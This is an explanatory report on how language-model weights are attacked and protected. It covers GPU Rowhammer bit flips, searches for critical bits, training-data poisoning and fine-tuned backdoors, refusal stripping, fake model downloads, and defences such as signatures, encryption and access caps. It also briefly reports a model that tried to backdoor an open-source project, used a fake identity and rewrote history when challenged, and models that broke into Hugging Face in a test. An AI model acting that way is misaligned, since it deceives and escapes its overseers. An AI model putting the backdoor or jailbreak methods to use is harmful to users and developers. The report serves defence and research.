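Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits along with the data. A simple version would store every bit four times, so that 1 becomes 1111. If one copy flips and leaves 1101, the majority is still 1, and the memory can repair it. If two copies flip and leave 1001, the memory can detect the error but can't correct it, because the original could have been either value. If three copies flip and leave 0001, the memory would wrongly correct it to 0000 and return the wrong value with no warning.

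Codes used in practice give similar protection with far fewer check bits. On the A6000, error correction takes up about 6.5% of the memory, and Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%. These overheads are modest, and error correction stopped GPUHammer.

In August 2026, the same laboratory published a much stronger attack, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which activates the rows that cause flips far more often than the decoys. With error correction off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation GPUs, compared with about 16 for GPUHammer. At that density, some flips land close enough together to defeat the error-correcting code. Across the four cards, the researchers counted 387 double flips and two triple flips within single 16-byte blocks, the unit that the code appears to protect.

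The researchers could test error correction only on the A6000, because the other three cards were in the cloud and the provider didn't let them switch it on. Hammering four banks of protected memory produced 94 errors that the error correction detected but couldn't repair, or about one per hour. It also produced one silent error, in which three bits flipped and the error correction mistakenly changed a fourth.

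Each unrepairable error kills every program on the GPU, which then needs a reset. If a cloud provider takes about 20 minutes to restore a machine, an attacker could keep it out of service for more than a fifth of the day. After nine such errors in one bank, the card reports itself as faulty and qualifies for replacement under Nvidia's returns policy.

The attacker can also use these errors to take over the host computer. After an unrepairable error, the GPU keeps running for up to 10 milliseconds and can use the damaged data in that time. Lin and colleagues targeted the tables that tell the GPU where each program's memory is, and gained full administrator rights on the host. Preparing the attack took about four days. The version that used these detected errors worked only if the host's memory isolation was off, but the version that used a silent error worked even with isolation on. Lin and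 colleagues did not attack a model's weights this way, but an intruder with such control could copy or overwrite any parameter on the machine.

Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026). (The article says the 387 double flips occurred with error correction on, but the researchers counted them with it off.) OSG (2026), a research-computing organisation, told its members that Nvidia advises leaving error correction on without relying on it alone, isolating the host's memory from the GPU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU. A driver update doesn't fully solve the problem, and The Next Web reports that the researchers think a complete fix needs new hardware.

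The danger is much less clear for the data-centre GPUs that run the largest models. Nvidia says the same attack caused no bit flips on the cards it tested with HBM2e, a type of memory used in data centres (CyberInsider, 2026). Lin and colleagues found none on their HBM cards either, though they think future attacks could be adapted to newer GPUs. Sims notes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody has reported a Rowhammer attack outside research.

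### Choosing the bit in a language model

GPUHammer damaged whichever weight happened to be stored in a weak memory cell. An attacker who knows a model's parameters can work out in advance which bit flips would do the most harm.

In *SBFA*, Guo and colleagues gave each weight a score:

score = |gradient| × largest allowed change

The gradient is the same slope that training uses, but the attacker uses it to increase the loss. The largest allowed change is the biggest one that a single bit flip can make while keeping the weight within the range of the other weights in its layer. In a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, this rules out turning 0.5 into 32,768. The biggest change left is flipping the sign, which gives −0.5. A check for abnormally large weights would therefore miss the change.

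This search is quick even for a language model with billions of weights. For Qwen3-14B, the researchers skipped nearly all of the 14.8 billion weights and calculated only 15,569 scores. They then tried the 100 best candidates on the model. The whole search took tens of minutes.

The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. For every model in bfloat16, they found a single bit flip that cut accuracy to zero on both a multiple-choice exam and a test of whether film reviews are positive. Guessing would have scored 25% and 50%, so the models had evidently stopped giving valid answers. When the researchers stored the models as 8-bit integers and attacked only those integers, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases. They measured accuracy on only 100 examples and reported the best of three searches, but a fall to zero is too large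 for chance to explain. The models also had more than one such bit each. Llama 3.1 8B in bfloat16 had 52 bits that, flipped individually, could push its exam score below the level of guessing.

Changing bits can cause harm even when the model's answers still make sense. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that in mixture-of-experts models, a few experts largely control when an answer ends. Changing a few bits in the router steers tokens away from those experts, so the model keeps writing until it reaches its length limit. Customers who pay by the token would notice a higher bill before they noticed anything wrong with the answers, because the output grew by up to 87 times while its meaning stayed largely intact.

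### Critical bits in models built on other models

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are built on a public language model. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested whether these models inherit the language model's weak points. They used five search methods to pick 64 bits each in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. They flipped each bit separately, first in the language model and then, without searching again, at the same position in three vision-language models built on it.

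The bits found by one method, AttentionBreaker, carried over almost perfectly to the vision-language models. All 64 of its bits for Llama-2 cut those models' accuracy by at least half, as did 62 or 63 of its 64 for Mistral. The developers of these models had trained them further, which can change the weights' values, but changing bits in the same positions still did damage. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning does not move super weights.

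The result does not hold for every model or search method. On Gemma-2, none of the bits that AttentionBreaker chose did serious damage, and only five or six of the 64 chosen by the best alternative method did. In the seven-model study, two of the three failures with 8-bit weights also involved a Gemma model. Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemma-2 has less extreme activations, but they didn't test this. On Llama-2 and Mistral, several of the methods also chose mostly bits that did little damage, so an attacker who picks the wrong method may gain nothing.

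Measuring accuracy alone can also miss a flipped bit. At least 14 single-bit flips made Llama-2 give the same answer, most often "A", to more than half of the exam questions, but each reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth. The model had answered only 47% of the questions correctly before the flips, so it had less accuracy to lose. An owner could spot the fault more easily by counting how often each answer came up than by looking only at the score.

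### Finding a bit and flipping it

The studies of language models mostly identify which bits are dangerous, while the hardware studies show that an attacker can flip bits, and few studies do both.

| Study | Searched for critical bits? | How the bits flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, *GPUHammer* | No | Hammering a GPU that ran image models |
| Lin and colleagues, *GPUThor* | No | Hammering GPUs, but not to alter model weights |
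| Guo and colleagues, *SBFA* | Yes | In software |
| Liu and Chen | Yes, and also traced random faults to single bits | In software |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | In software |
| Lin and colleagues, *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* | Yes | The attack plan relies on Rowhammer |

To flip a chosen bit in a running model, the attacker has to get it onto a weak memory cell that flips in the right direction. On the A6000, GPUThor found about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, or one for every 75,000 bits, so a given critical bit is unlikely to land on a weak cell by luck. If a model has 50 critical bits, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 1,500 each time the model is placed at random in memory. An attacker who has mapped the weak cells and can influence where the model goes would have better odds. Error correction would then repair most of the flips.

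Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, report the whole sequence on a language model. They searched for critical bits in models stored as GGUF files, a format popular for running models on ordinary computers, and say they flipped one by repeated memory access in as little as 31.7 seconds. The model's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0%. They call the attack remote, but their program had to run on the victim's machine. They also say little about the memory they used or how the bit ended up in a weak cell, so the claim needs replication before anyone relies on the 31.7-second figure.

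### How public parameters help the attacker

An attacker needs the parameters to calculate gradients. Anyone can download those of an open-weight model, search for bits to change on their own hardware with no time limit, and test each candidate before attacking the target. The Groundhog study assumes full access on the grounds that many mixture-of-experts models are public. Every downloaded copy of a model has the same parameters in the same order, so the results of one search can be used to attack many companies.

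Keeping a fine-tuned version secret may not help, because an attacker can search the public original instead, as the results for Llama-2 and Mistral show. Secrecy also doesn't stop blind attacks like GPUHammer, whose success depended on the number format. It does help protect a model's integrity against the careful one-bit attacks on language models, by making them much harder.

Defenders can run the same searches to find their own model's critical bits. They could then give extra protection to the few weights that contain those bits, an idea Wang and colleagues leave for future work.

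### Detecting a flip

A checksum, a number calculated from the stored parameters, can reveal that they have changed. The nine parameters of the small network add up to 5.5. If a sign flip changes hidden unit 2's weight from 0.5 to -0.5, the total becomes 4.5, and a program that compares it with the stored total can raise an alarm. Two flips could cancel out in a plain sum, so it is safer to use a cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum designed to make it practically impossible to find different parameters with the same hash.

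Checking the file before loading it is not enough, because Rowhammer changes the copy in memory afterwards. The program has to keep rereading the weights while the model runs. For gpt-oss-120b, each check reads 60.8 GiB, and the model may give wrong answers between checks. Liu and Chen note that the overhead of such checks depends heavily on the hardware and on how the program reads memory. An owner who finds a flip can repair the model simply by reloading it from a clean file.

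Operators can also watch the memory's count of repaired errors, since a sudden rise may mean that someone is hammering the memory. Lin and colleagues warn in *GPUThor* that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. They recommend stronger error-correcting codes, which would use more memory and bandwidth, and memory that counts how often each row is activated.

### Rotating the weights

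Liu and Chen's own defence makes the model less dependent on any one weight. It mixes the activations before they enter a layer and mixes the layer's weights to match, so the output stays the same.

Suppose a unit receives activations of 6 and 0.2 through weights of 0.2 and 0.5. Its total is 6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3. The simplest rotation replaces two numbers a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The activations become about 4.38 and 4.10, the weights become about 0.49 and −0.21, and the total is still 1.3. The rotation makes the total less sensitive to errors in the first weight but more sensitive to errors in the second. An error of 1 in the first weight now adds 4.38 to the total instead of 6, and the same error in the second adds 4.10 instead of 0.2.

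With more channels, each gets a smaller share. Spreading an activation of 6 evenly over 768 channels leaves about 0.22 in each, close to the ordinary level in OPT-125M. The layer's output XW equals (XQ)(QᵀW), where X holds the activations, W holds the weights and Q is the rotation, because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The developer can rotate the weights once in advance, but the computer has to rotate the activations every time the model runs.

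None of the protected models that Liu and Chen tested failed in 1,000 trials with random bit flips. An attacker had to change thousands of bits in a protected model to reproduce a particular failure that otherwise takes a single flip. On an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, the defence needed less than 0.6% more storage. It slowed prompt processing by 5–14% and answer generation by 0.5–10%, which is similar to the slowdown from error correction on the A6000.

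An attacker who has the rotated weights can still search them for new critical bits. In Liu and Chen's tests of such searches, the defence did at least as well as every alternative they compared it with, but it did not make the models immune. It also covers only the 8-bit weights in the large matrices, leaving embeddings, normalisation values and quantization scales exposed.

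## Altered models: hidden backdoors and removed safeguards

If a flipped bit wrecks a model, its owner may notice. An attacker can often gain more by altering the parameters to add or remove a behaviour while keeping the model working. A backdoor is an added behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase, is present. People most often remove a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests.

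Changing one number in the nine-parameter network is enough to create a simple backdoor. Suppose an intruder changes the output weight on hidden unit 1 from 2 to −10. Whenever the second input is at least half the first, hidden unit 1 is off and the answer doesn't change, so (1, 2) still gives 3.5. But for (4, 1), the answer falls from 13 to 1. A system that accepts cases scoring above 3 would now reject (4, 1). The owner would not notice the change if all the test cases resembled (1, 2).

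An attacker can also make a model behave badly through its input alone. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how the security company Mindgard interfered with the standing instructions that steer the replies of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, so that the model appeared to be running in a safe test environment. Kimi then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. This kind of attack affects only the conversations in which someone uses it, whereas an altered parameter affects everyone who uses that copy of the model.

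### Poisoned training data

An attacker can influence a model's parameters without access to the parameter file by adding text to the training data, which is called data poisoning. Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

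Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about the same number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a small model or a large one. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

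Getting 250 documents into a training set looks feasible. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text posted through a web page's comment form has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data. At that rate, an attacker would need to post on about 190,000 pages, which they could do with automated commenting.

Gibberish is little more than a nuisance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something complex, such as stealing data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to that in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the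 attacker's web address, and the attacker could change that script at any time.

Their most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking documents, such as a programmer's note about a routine fix, that presented the command as the normal response to the trigger. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the targeted company's machines. After clean fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, the backdoor worked for these shares of the test prompts:

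| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they performed as well as clean models on capability tests.

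The poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues needed. The attack on the largest model still worked some of the time with about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to what they needed. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to make a model sometimes show a complex behaviour, but making it do so reliably seems to take many more.

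Later training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw one fade slowly as pretraining continued. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference tuning deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage. The same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost untouched. The results probably differ because the deactivated backdoor controlled refusals, which the preference tuning was also teaching. Hu and colleagues' later stages contained nothing that contradicted what the model had learned about file paths.

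### Fine-tuning a public model

Starting from a finished open-weight model makes an attacker's job much easier. The security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and described it in *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026. The training set had 500 clean examples of a coding assistant using its tools and 125 poisoned ones. In the poisoned examples, the user's message ended with a trigger phrase, and a command to download and run a script replaced the correct reply. A small LoRA adapter learned to produce the command in response to the trigger after about two and a half hours of training on one rented GPU, which cost about $8.

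The team then ran the model through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The trigger worked in all 50 tests with it, and the model chose the right action in all 50 tests without it. When the trigger appeared, the script sent the project's passwords and keys to a server the researchers controlled. With only 50 tests, the trigger's true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 94%, but that is still more than an attacker needs.

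The number of poisoned examples an attack needs varies widely. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a simpler task, ProjectDiscovery needed only 15 out of 1,500 for the trigger to work 75–98% of the time. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, used ten to make a model write insecure code, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. But *SilentCall* (2026), which hid unwanted tool use in agents, never reached its 90% success mark with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Its results support Souly and colleagues' conclusion that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the number needed evidently depends on the behaviour and on how reliable the attacker wants it to be.

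A backdoor's trigger can be the subject of a request instead of a fixed phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes backdoors of this kind in five models. They are harder to train, but a defender has no particular string to search for.

### BadEngram and the lookup memory

Fogel and colleagues' BadEngram attack changed only 0.019% of the parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model has 176 billion parameters, including a lookup memory of trained rows. The researchers retrained the six sets of numbers that control how retrieved rows affect the rest of the model, which contain 32.8 million parameters. They left the rows themselves and the rest of the network unchanged.

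The aim was to make the model comply with harmful requests when a meaningless string appeared. Fogel and colleagues trained a separate altered version for each of two standard sets of such requests, which they worded to get around refusals. The table gives the share of requests for which the model provided real help:

| Version | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without trigger | 1.7% | 0% |
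| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0% |
| Altered, without trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

An AI model judged the answers, and a human reviewer disagreed with it on two of the 165 that followed the trigger. On 100 ordinary factual questions, one altered version got 84 right and the original got 87, a difference too small to raise suspicion. The backdoor failed about half the time on HarmBench, so it is less reliable than ProjectDiscovery's.

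To test whether the memory carried the backdoor, the researchers also built a model with 14.2 million parameters that chose among five tools. When the trigger was in the text, the model chose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time. When they replaced the values retrieved from memory with those from a clean run, the rate fell to 0.15%, although the trigger was still in the text. An owner who verified only the main network would have missed the change in either model. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, verifying the lookup table as well would not have revealed it, because the altered numbers are between the table and the main network.

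### Conversions, downloads and running systems

Many people download a model that someone other than its developer has compressed or converted to another format. In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia published guidance for companies on the risks of open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026) announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. They warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can accidentally weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance on tasks, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Someone converting a model can also weaken its safeguards on purpose. Because compression changes nearly every stored number, a user can't detect this tampering simply by comparing the file with the original.

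An attacker can use a download site to pass off one model as another. In May 2026 a page on Hugging Face imitated Privacy Filter, a small model OpenAI had released the month before, and copied its description almost word for word. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the fake reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though its makers may have inflated that number. Investigators found six more pages with similar code, five of them labelled as GGUF versions of models.

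An attacker who breaks into the machine running a model can overwrite parameters or flip bits in the copy held in memory, leaving the file on disk unchanged.

### Files that run code

The fake Privacy Filter did its harm through a script, not through altered parameters. Its instructions told users to start the model with the script, which on Windows installed a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and other files.

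Some model files can run code just by being loaded. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding data. A computer follows those instructions when it loads the file, so an attacker can include harmful ones. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, warn that a download site's own scans don't guarantee that a file is safe.

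The safetensors format removes this danger from the parameter file, but not from the code that comes with it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that tampered model code alone can steal passwords and personal details from a company's fine-tuning data, even when the company trains the model on its own machines. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor is in the parameters themselves, so it would work just as well from a safetensors file.

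### Removing refusals

Anyone who holds a model's parameters can now remove its refusals with little skill. In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using publicly available software and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which carries the newspaper's account, adds that the software's creator removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He said people had used the software to make more than 3,500 altered models and had downloaded these 13 million times. Google replied that the technique is a known challenge for all open models and that it tests its own models before release.

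Hugging Face listed about 600 models altered by this technique in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to the radio station WYSU (2026). CBS News later counted more than 8,000 search results. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot benchmark on terrorist misuse in which such models had almost no safeguards left.

Some people have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models in July, leading American models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. Both security teams and criminals can adapt a model to such work if they have its parameters.

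### Attempts to build resistant models

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train a model so that its refusals survive tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with such defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings, as a determined attacker would. They scored each harmful answer from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing it was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its knowledge is less dangerous.

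All 21 models reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that designers often report that their defences resist thousands of steps of hostile training, but even the best last only several hundred when someone else attacks them. Designers may also prepare for the wrong attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that two prominent defences assume an attacker must teach the model something harmful by fine-tuning it. That teaching is unnecessary if the model already has the harmful knowledge.

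Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model looks more promising. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered it from the pretraining data, and the resulting models withstood a larger amount of hostile fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. OpenAI also filtered the training data of its gpt-oss models. But anyone with the missing material can still supply it through more training or in a prompt. Kawin Ethayarajh, a professor of applied AI, told the Financial Times that a filtered model might also lack the knowledge to recognise when someone is using it for harm. Filtering is also poorly suited to subjects such as programming, where attackers and defenders need mostly the same knowledge.

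### Why testing cannot show that a file is unaltered

When a company tests a model it has downloaded, good results don't establish that nobody has altered it. The Microsoft and Nvidia guidance states, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

Backdoors are hard to find by testing, partly because there are so many possible triggers. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-token sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 10 billion years. Random testing therefore has almost no chance of finding a trigger like ProjectDiscovery's, and the usual benchmarks measure only how the model behaves without it.

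Even if a model behaved well on every input, someone could still have altered its parameters, because different sets of parameters can give identical answers. Bad behaviour does not prove tampering either, since the original model may have the same flaw.

Tests still help show whether a model suits a particular job. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the two companies released Model Risk Bench, a shared set of such tests, on 1 December 2026.

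Researchers are also looking for backdoors inside the model instead of waiting for a trigger to turn up. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies several typical properties of backdoors that a scanner could look for. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to remove unknown backdoors by planting a known one and then training the model to forget it. In tests where several backdoors were present, removing the known one also removed 52 of 60 others. But traces of the original triggers remained in the middle layers, and a defender who doesn't know which backdoors a model had can't be sure they are gone.

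### What a signature proves

The guidance recommends establishing where a file came from before testing how it behaves, and a cryptographic signature is the usual means. It works in three steps:

1. The developer calculates a hash of every file in the release.
2. The developer signs the list of hashes with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have.
3. The user recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the developer's public key, which anyone may know.

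If everything matches, someone signed these exact files with that key. An unsigned hash on the download page offers less protection, because an intruder who replaces the file may be able to replace the hash too. Under the guidance, companies should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

How much the check can reveal depends on where the alteration happened:

| Point of alteration | Would the original developer's signature reveal it? |
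|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | No, because the developer signs the poisoned model |
| Fine-tuning by someone else | Yes |
| Conversion or compression | It reveals a change, but not whether the change is harmful |
| Replacement at a download site | Yes |
| The running system | No, unless the program also checks the copy in memory |

The signature has to cover everything that affects the model's answers, including adapters, tokenizers and memory tables. Fogel and colleagues built a program that compares a whole release with a signed list. It accepted the original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and rejected their altered version. They acknowledge that the program would also accept a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it.

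A valid signature also doesn't prove that the right person used the key. In May 2026 attackers stole credentials from several software projects, including some of Mistral's, and published infected packages through the projects' own release systems. Those systems signed the packages as usual, so they looked legitimate, according to Xakep's *Код червя Shai-Hulud опубликовали на GitHub* (2026). The packages contained software, not model parameters, but a developer who signs models automatically runs the same risk.

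If a model file has no signature, a company may still be able to work out which model it descends from. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes software that compares features such as the relationships between token embeddings. These features survive fine-tuning, so the software can expose a false claim about a model's origin. For the same reason, it is unlikely to detect a small backdoor.

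### Bad behaviour from intact parameters

A model can behave badly even when its parameters exactly match the developer's file, so a match would not have prevented any of the following incidents. Mindgard got weapons instructions from Kimi without altering the model. OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face while running with reduced safeguards in an internal test. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model spent 34 hours trying to insert the backdoor, then used a fake identity and rewrote the project's history when challenged.

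Poisoned training data makes it unclear what counts as an intact model. The developer trained the model as planned and meant to release it, but an outsider influenced its parameter values. Users of most open-weight models can't investigate whether this happened themselves because, as F5 Labs notes, developers usually don't disclose the training data.

This objection is right about what integrity can't guarantee, but integrity is still necessary. A hospital that uses gpt-oss-120b can rely on OpenAI's tests and outside researchers' reports of flaws only if its copy has the parameters they examined. If its copy is different, the hospital doesn't know which of the published findings apply. Even with an identical copy, it still needs filters on inputs and outputs, limits on what the model may do, and people who check the model's work.

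## How parameters are protected in storage, in transit and in use

A valid signature shows that a model file is genuine, but it doesn't stop anyone from reading the file. Encryption can prevent that while the parameters are on disk or moving between machines. It is much harder to use in the chips that run the model, because they need the decrypted weights for their calculations.

### Encrypting stored and moving parameters

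Encryption uses a key, a secret string of bits, to scramble data so that only someone with the key can restore it. For example, a weight stored as the 8-bit integer 5 is 00000101 in binary, and the key might be 10011100. A simple cipher compares the two strings and writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. The result is 10011001, which is −103 as a signed 8-bit integer. Applying the same key to this result gives back 5. Someone who sees only −103 learns nothing about the weight, because each of the 256 possible weights has a key that would have produced it. To encrypt a whole file, a practical cipher can generate a long stream of key bits from one short key.

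In its 2024 study of weight theft, RAND recommends encryption keys of at least 128 bits at its lowest security level and 256 bits at the next. Trying every possible 128-bit key at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years, so a thief would do better to steal the key or look for an unencrypted copy. RAND therefore also recommends that developers keep their keys in a dedicated management system and require authentication to use them. At the highest level, it rules out any way of recovering a lost key, so a developer who loses the key also loses that copy of the model.

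The simple cipher keeps the weight secret but does not protect its integrity. If an intruder flips the first bit of the encrypted weight, it decrypts to −123 instead of 5, with no warning. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for organisations that deploy AI, recommends encrypting weights to protect both confidentiality and integrity, but encryption protects integrity only if it can detect changes. Authenticated encryption detects them by storing a short tag calculated from the data and a secret key. An intruder without the key can't produce the right tag for an altered file.

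Encrypted transfers face a newer threat. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other officials called the risk neither immediate nor widespread, according to Daily Sabah. Foreign intelligence services may already be recording encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, which Proto Thema calls "harvest now, decrypt later". The Israeli news site ynet reports that technology companies responded by urging a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Those newer standards mainly replace the methods two computers use to agree on a key, so the weakness is probably in those methods and not in the cipher that scrambles the data.

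A spy who decrypted a recorded transfer years later would probably get an obsolete model, though any private text in it could still be sensitive.

### Why encryption isn't enough while a model runs

Suppose a weight of 5 is encrypted as −103 and receives an activation of 2. The product should be 10, but multiplying the encrypted value by 2 gives −206, which does not decrypt to 10. Some ciphers allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but so far they have been too slow to serve large language models.

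An ordinary server decrypts the weights when it loads them, and they stay readable in memory while the service runs. Even if the disk is encrypted, anyone with administrator rights on the machine can copy them from memory, including an intruder who gained those rights through an attack such as GPUThor.

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights even from the machine's administrator. It typically works in four steps:

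1. The processor sets aside an isolated region, called a trusted execution environment, which the operating system can't read. It encrypts whatever this region stores in main memory.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the program in the region and signs it with a key tied to the chip. This step is called attestation.
3. The model's owner checks the signature and the hash, and releases the decryption key only if the region contains the approved program.
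4. The program decrypts the weights inside the region, runs the model and passes out only the answers.

For a large model, the protected region has to include the GPUs. RAND sets stricter conditions than the basic scheme. The key that encrypts the weights should be generated inside the region and never leave it. The region should run only signed, audited code, which must be unable to output weights or keys. The hardware should also resist physical attack.

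The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in 2024 the GPU versions were not ready for everyday use and had no protection against physical attack.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that showed why physical protection matters. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they put a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The Intel and AMD processors they attacked produce the same ciphertext whenever they encrypt the same value at the same memory address. The researchers used these repetitions to work out secret keys, including attestation keys.

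With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and the model's owner may then send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. Researchers have shown that this also undermines confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on a trusted processor. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will prevent the kind of physical attack used to steal the attestation key.

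Confidential computing reduces the number of people a developer has to trust, but guards are still needed because a bribed technician might attach a device to the memory, which a remote hacker can't do. It also can't help if the approved program has a flaw that leaks weights, or if a rival distils the model from its answers.

### Limiting what employees can do

Few of the many researchers who work with a model's weights need to read them all. RAND recommends that, from Security Level 3 upwards, even authorised employees use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. For example, a researcher could submit inputs and receive the model's final activations, or submit gradients for the software to pass back through the network, without seeing the weights.

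Such software is easy to get wrong. Even a function that returns one weight at a time would let someone copy the whole nine-parameter network in nine calls, and a program can make billions of calls. Letting researchers define their own loss function is also risky, because an employee could set the loss to the value of a particular weight and read it from the result.

RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them freely on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. These limits would slow some research, because many common tools for debugging a model or studying how it works need full access to the weights. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

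### Capping outbound traffic

A large model takes a long time to move, so a developer can slow a theft by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights.

RAND gives the example of a server on which researchers may run any code they like, but which returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take:

1 terabyte ÷ 400 kilobytes per hour = 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years

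The thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, and RAND warns that even a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is no more than a tenth of the file. Stealing a tenth would still take more than 28 years, far longer than a model is likely to stay ahead of its competitors.

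A higher cap gives much less protection. RAND also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher per month, with perhaps 50 accounts. The total across accounts matters more than the limit on each one, because an intruder who controlled all 50 could remove 50 gigabytes a month and have a tenth of the model in two months.

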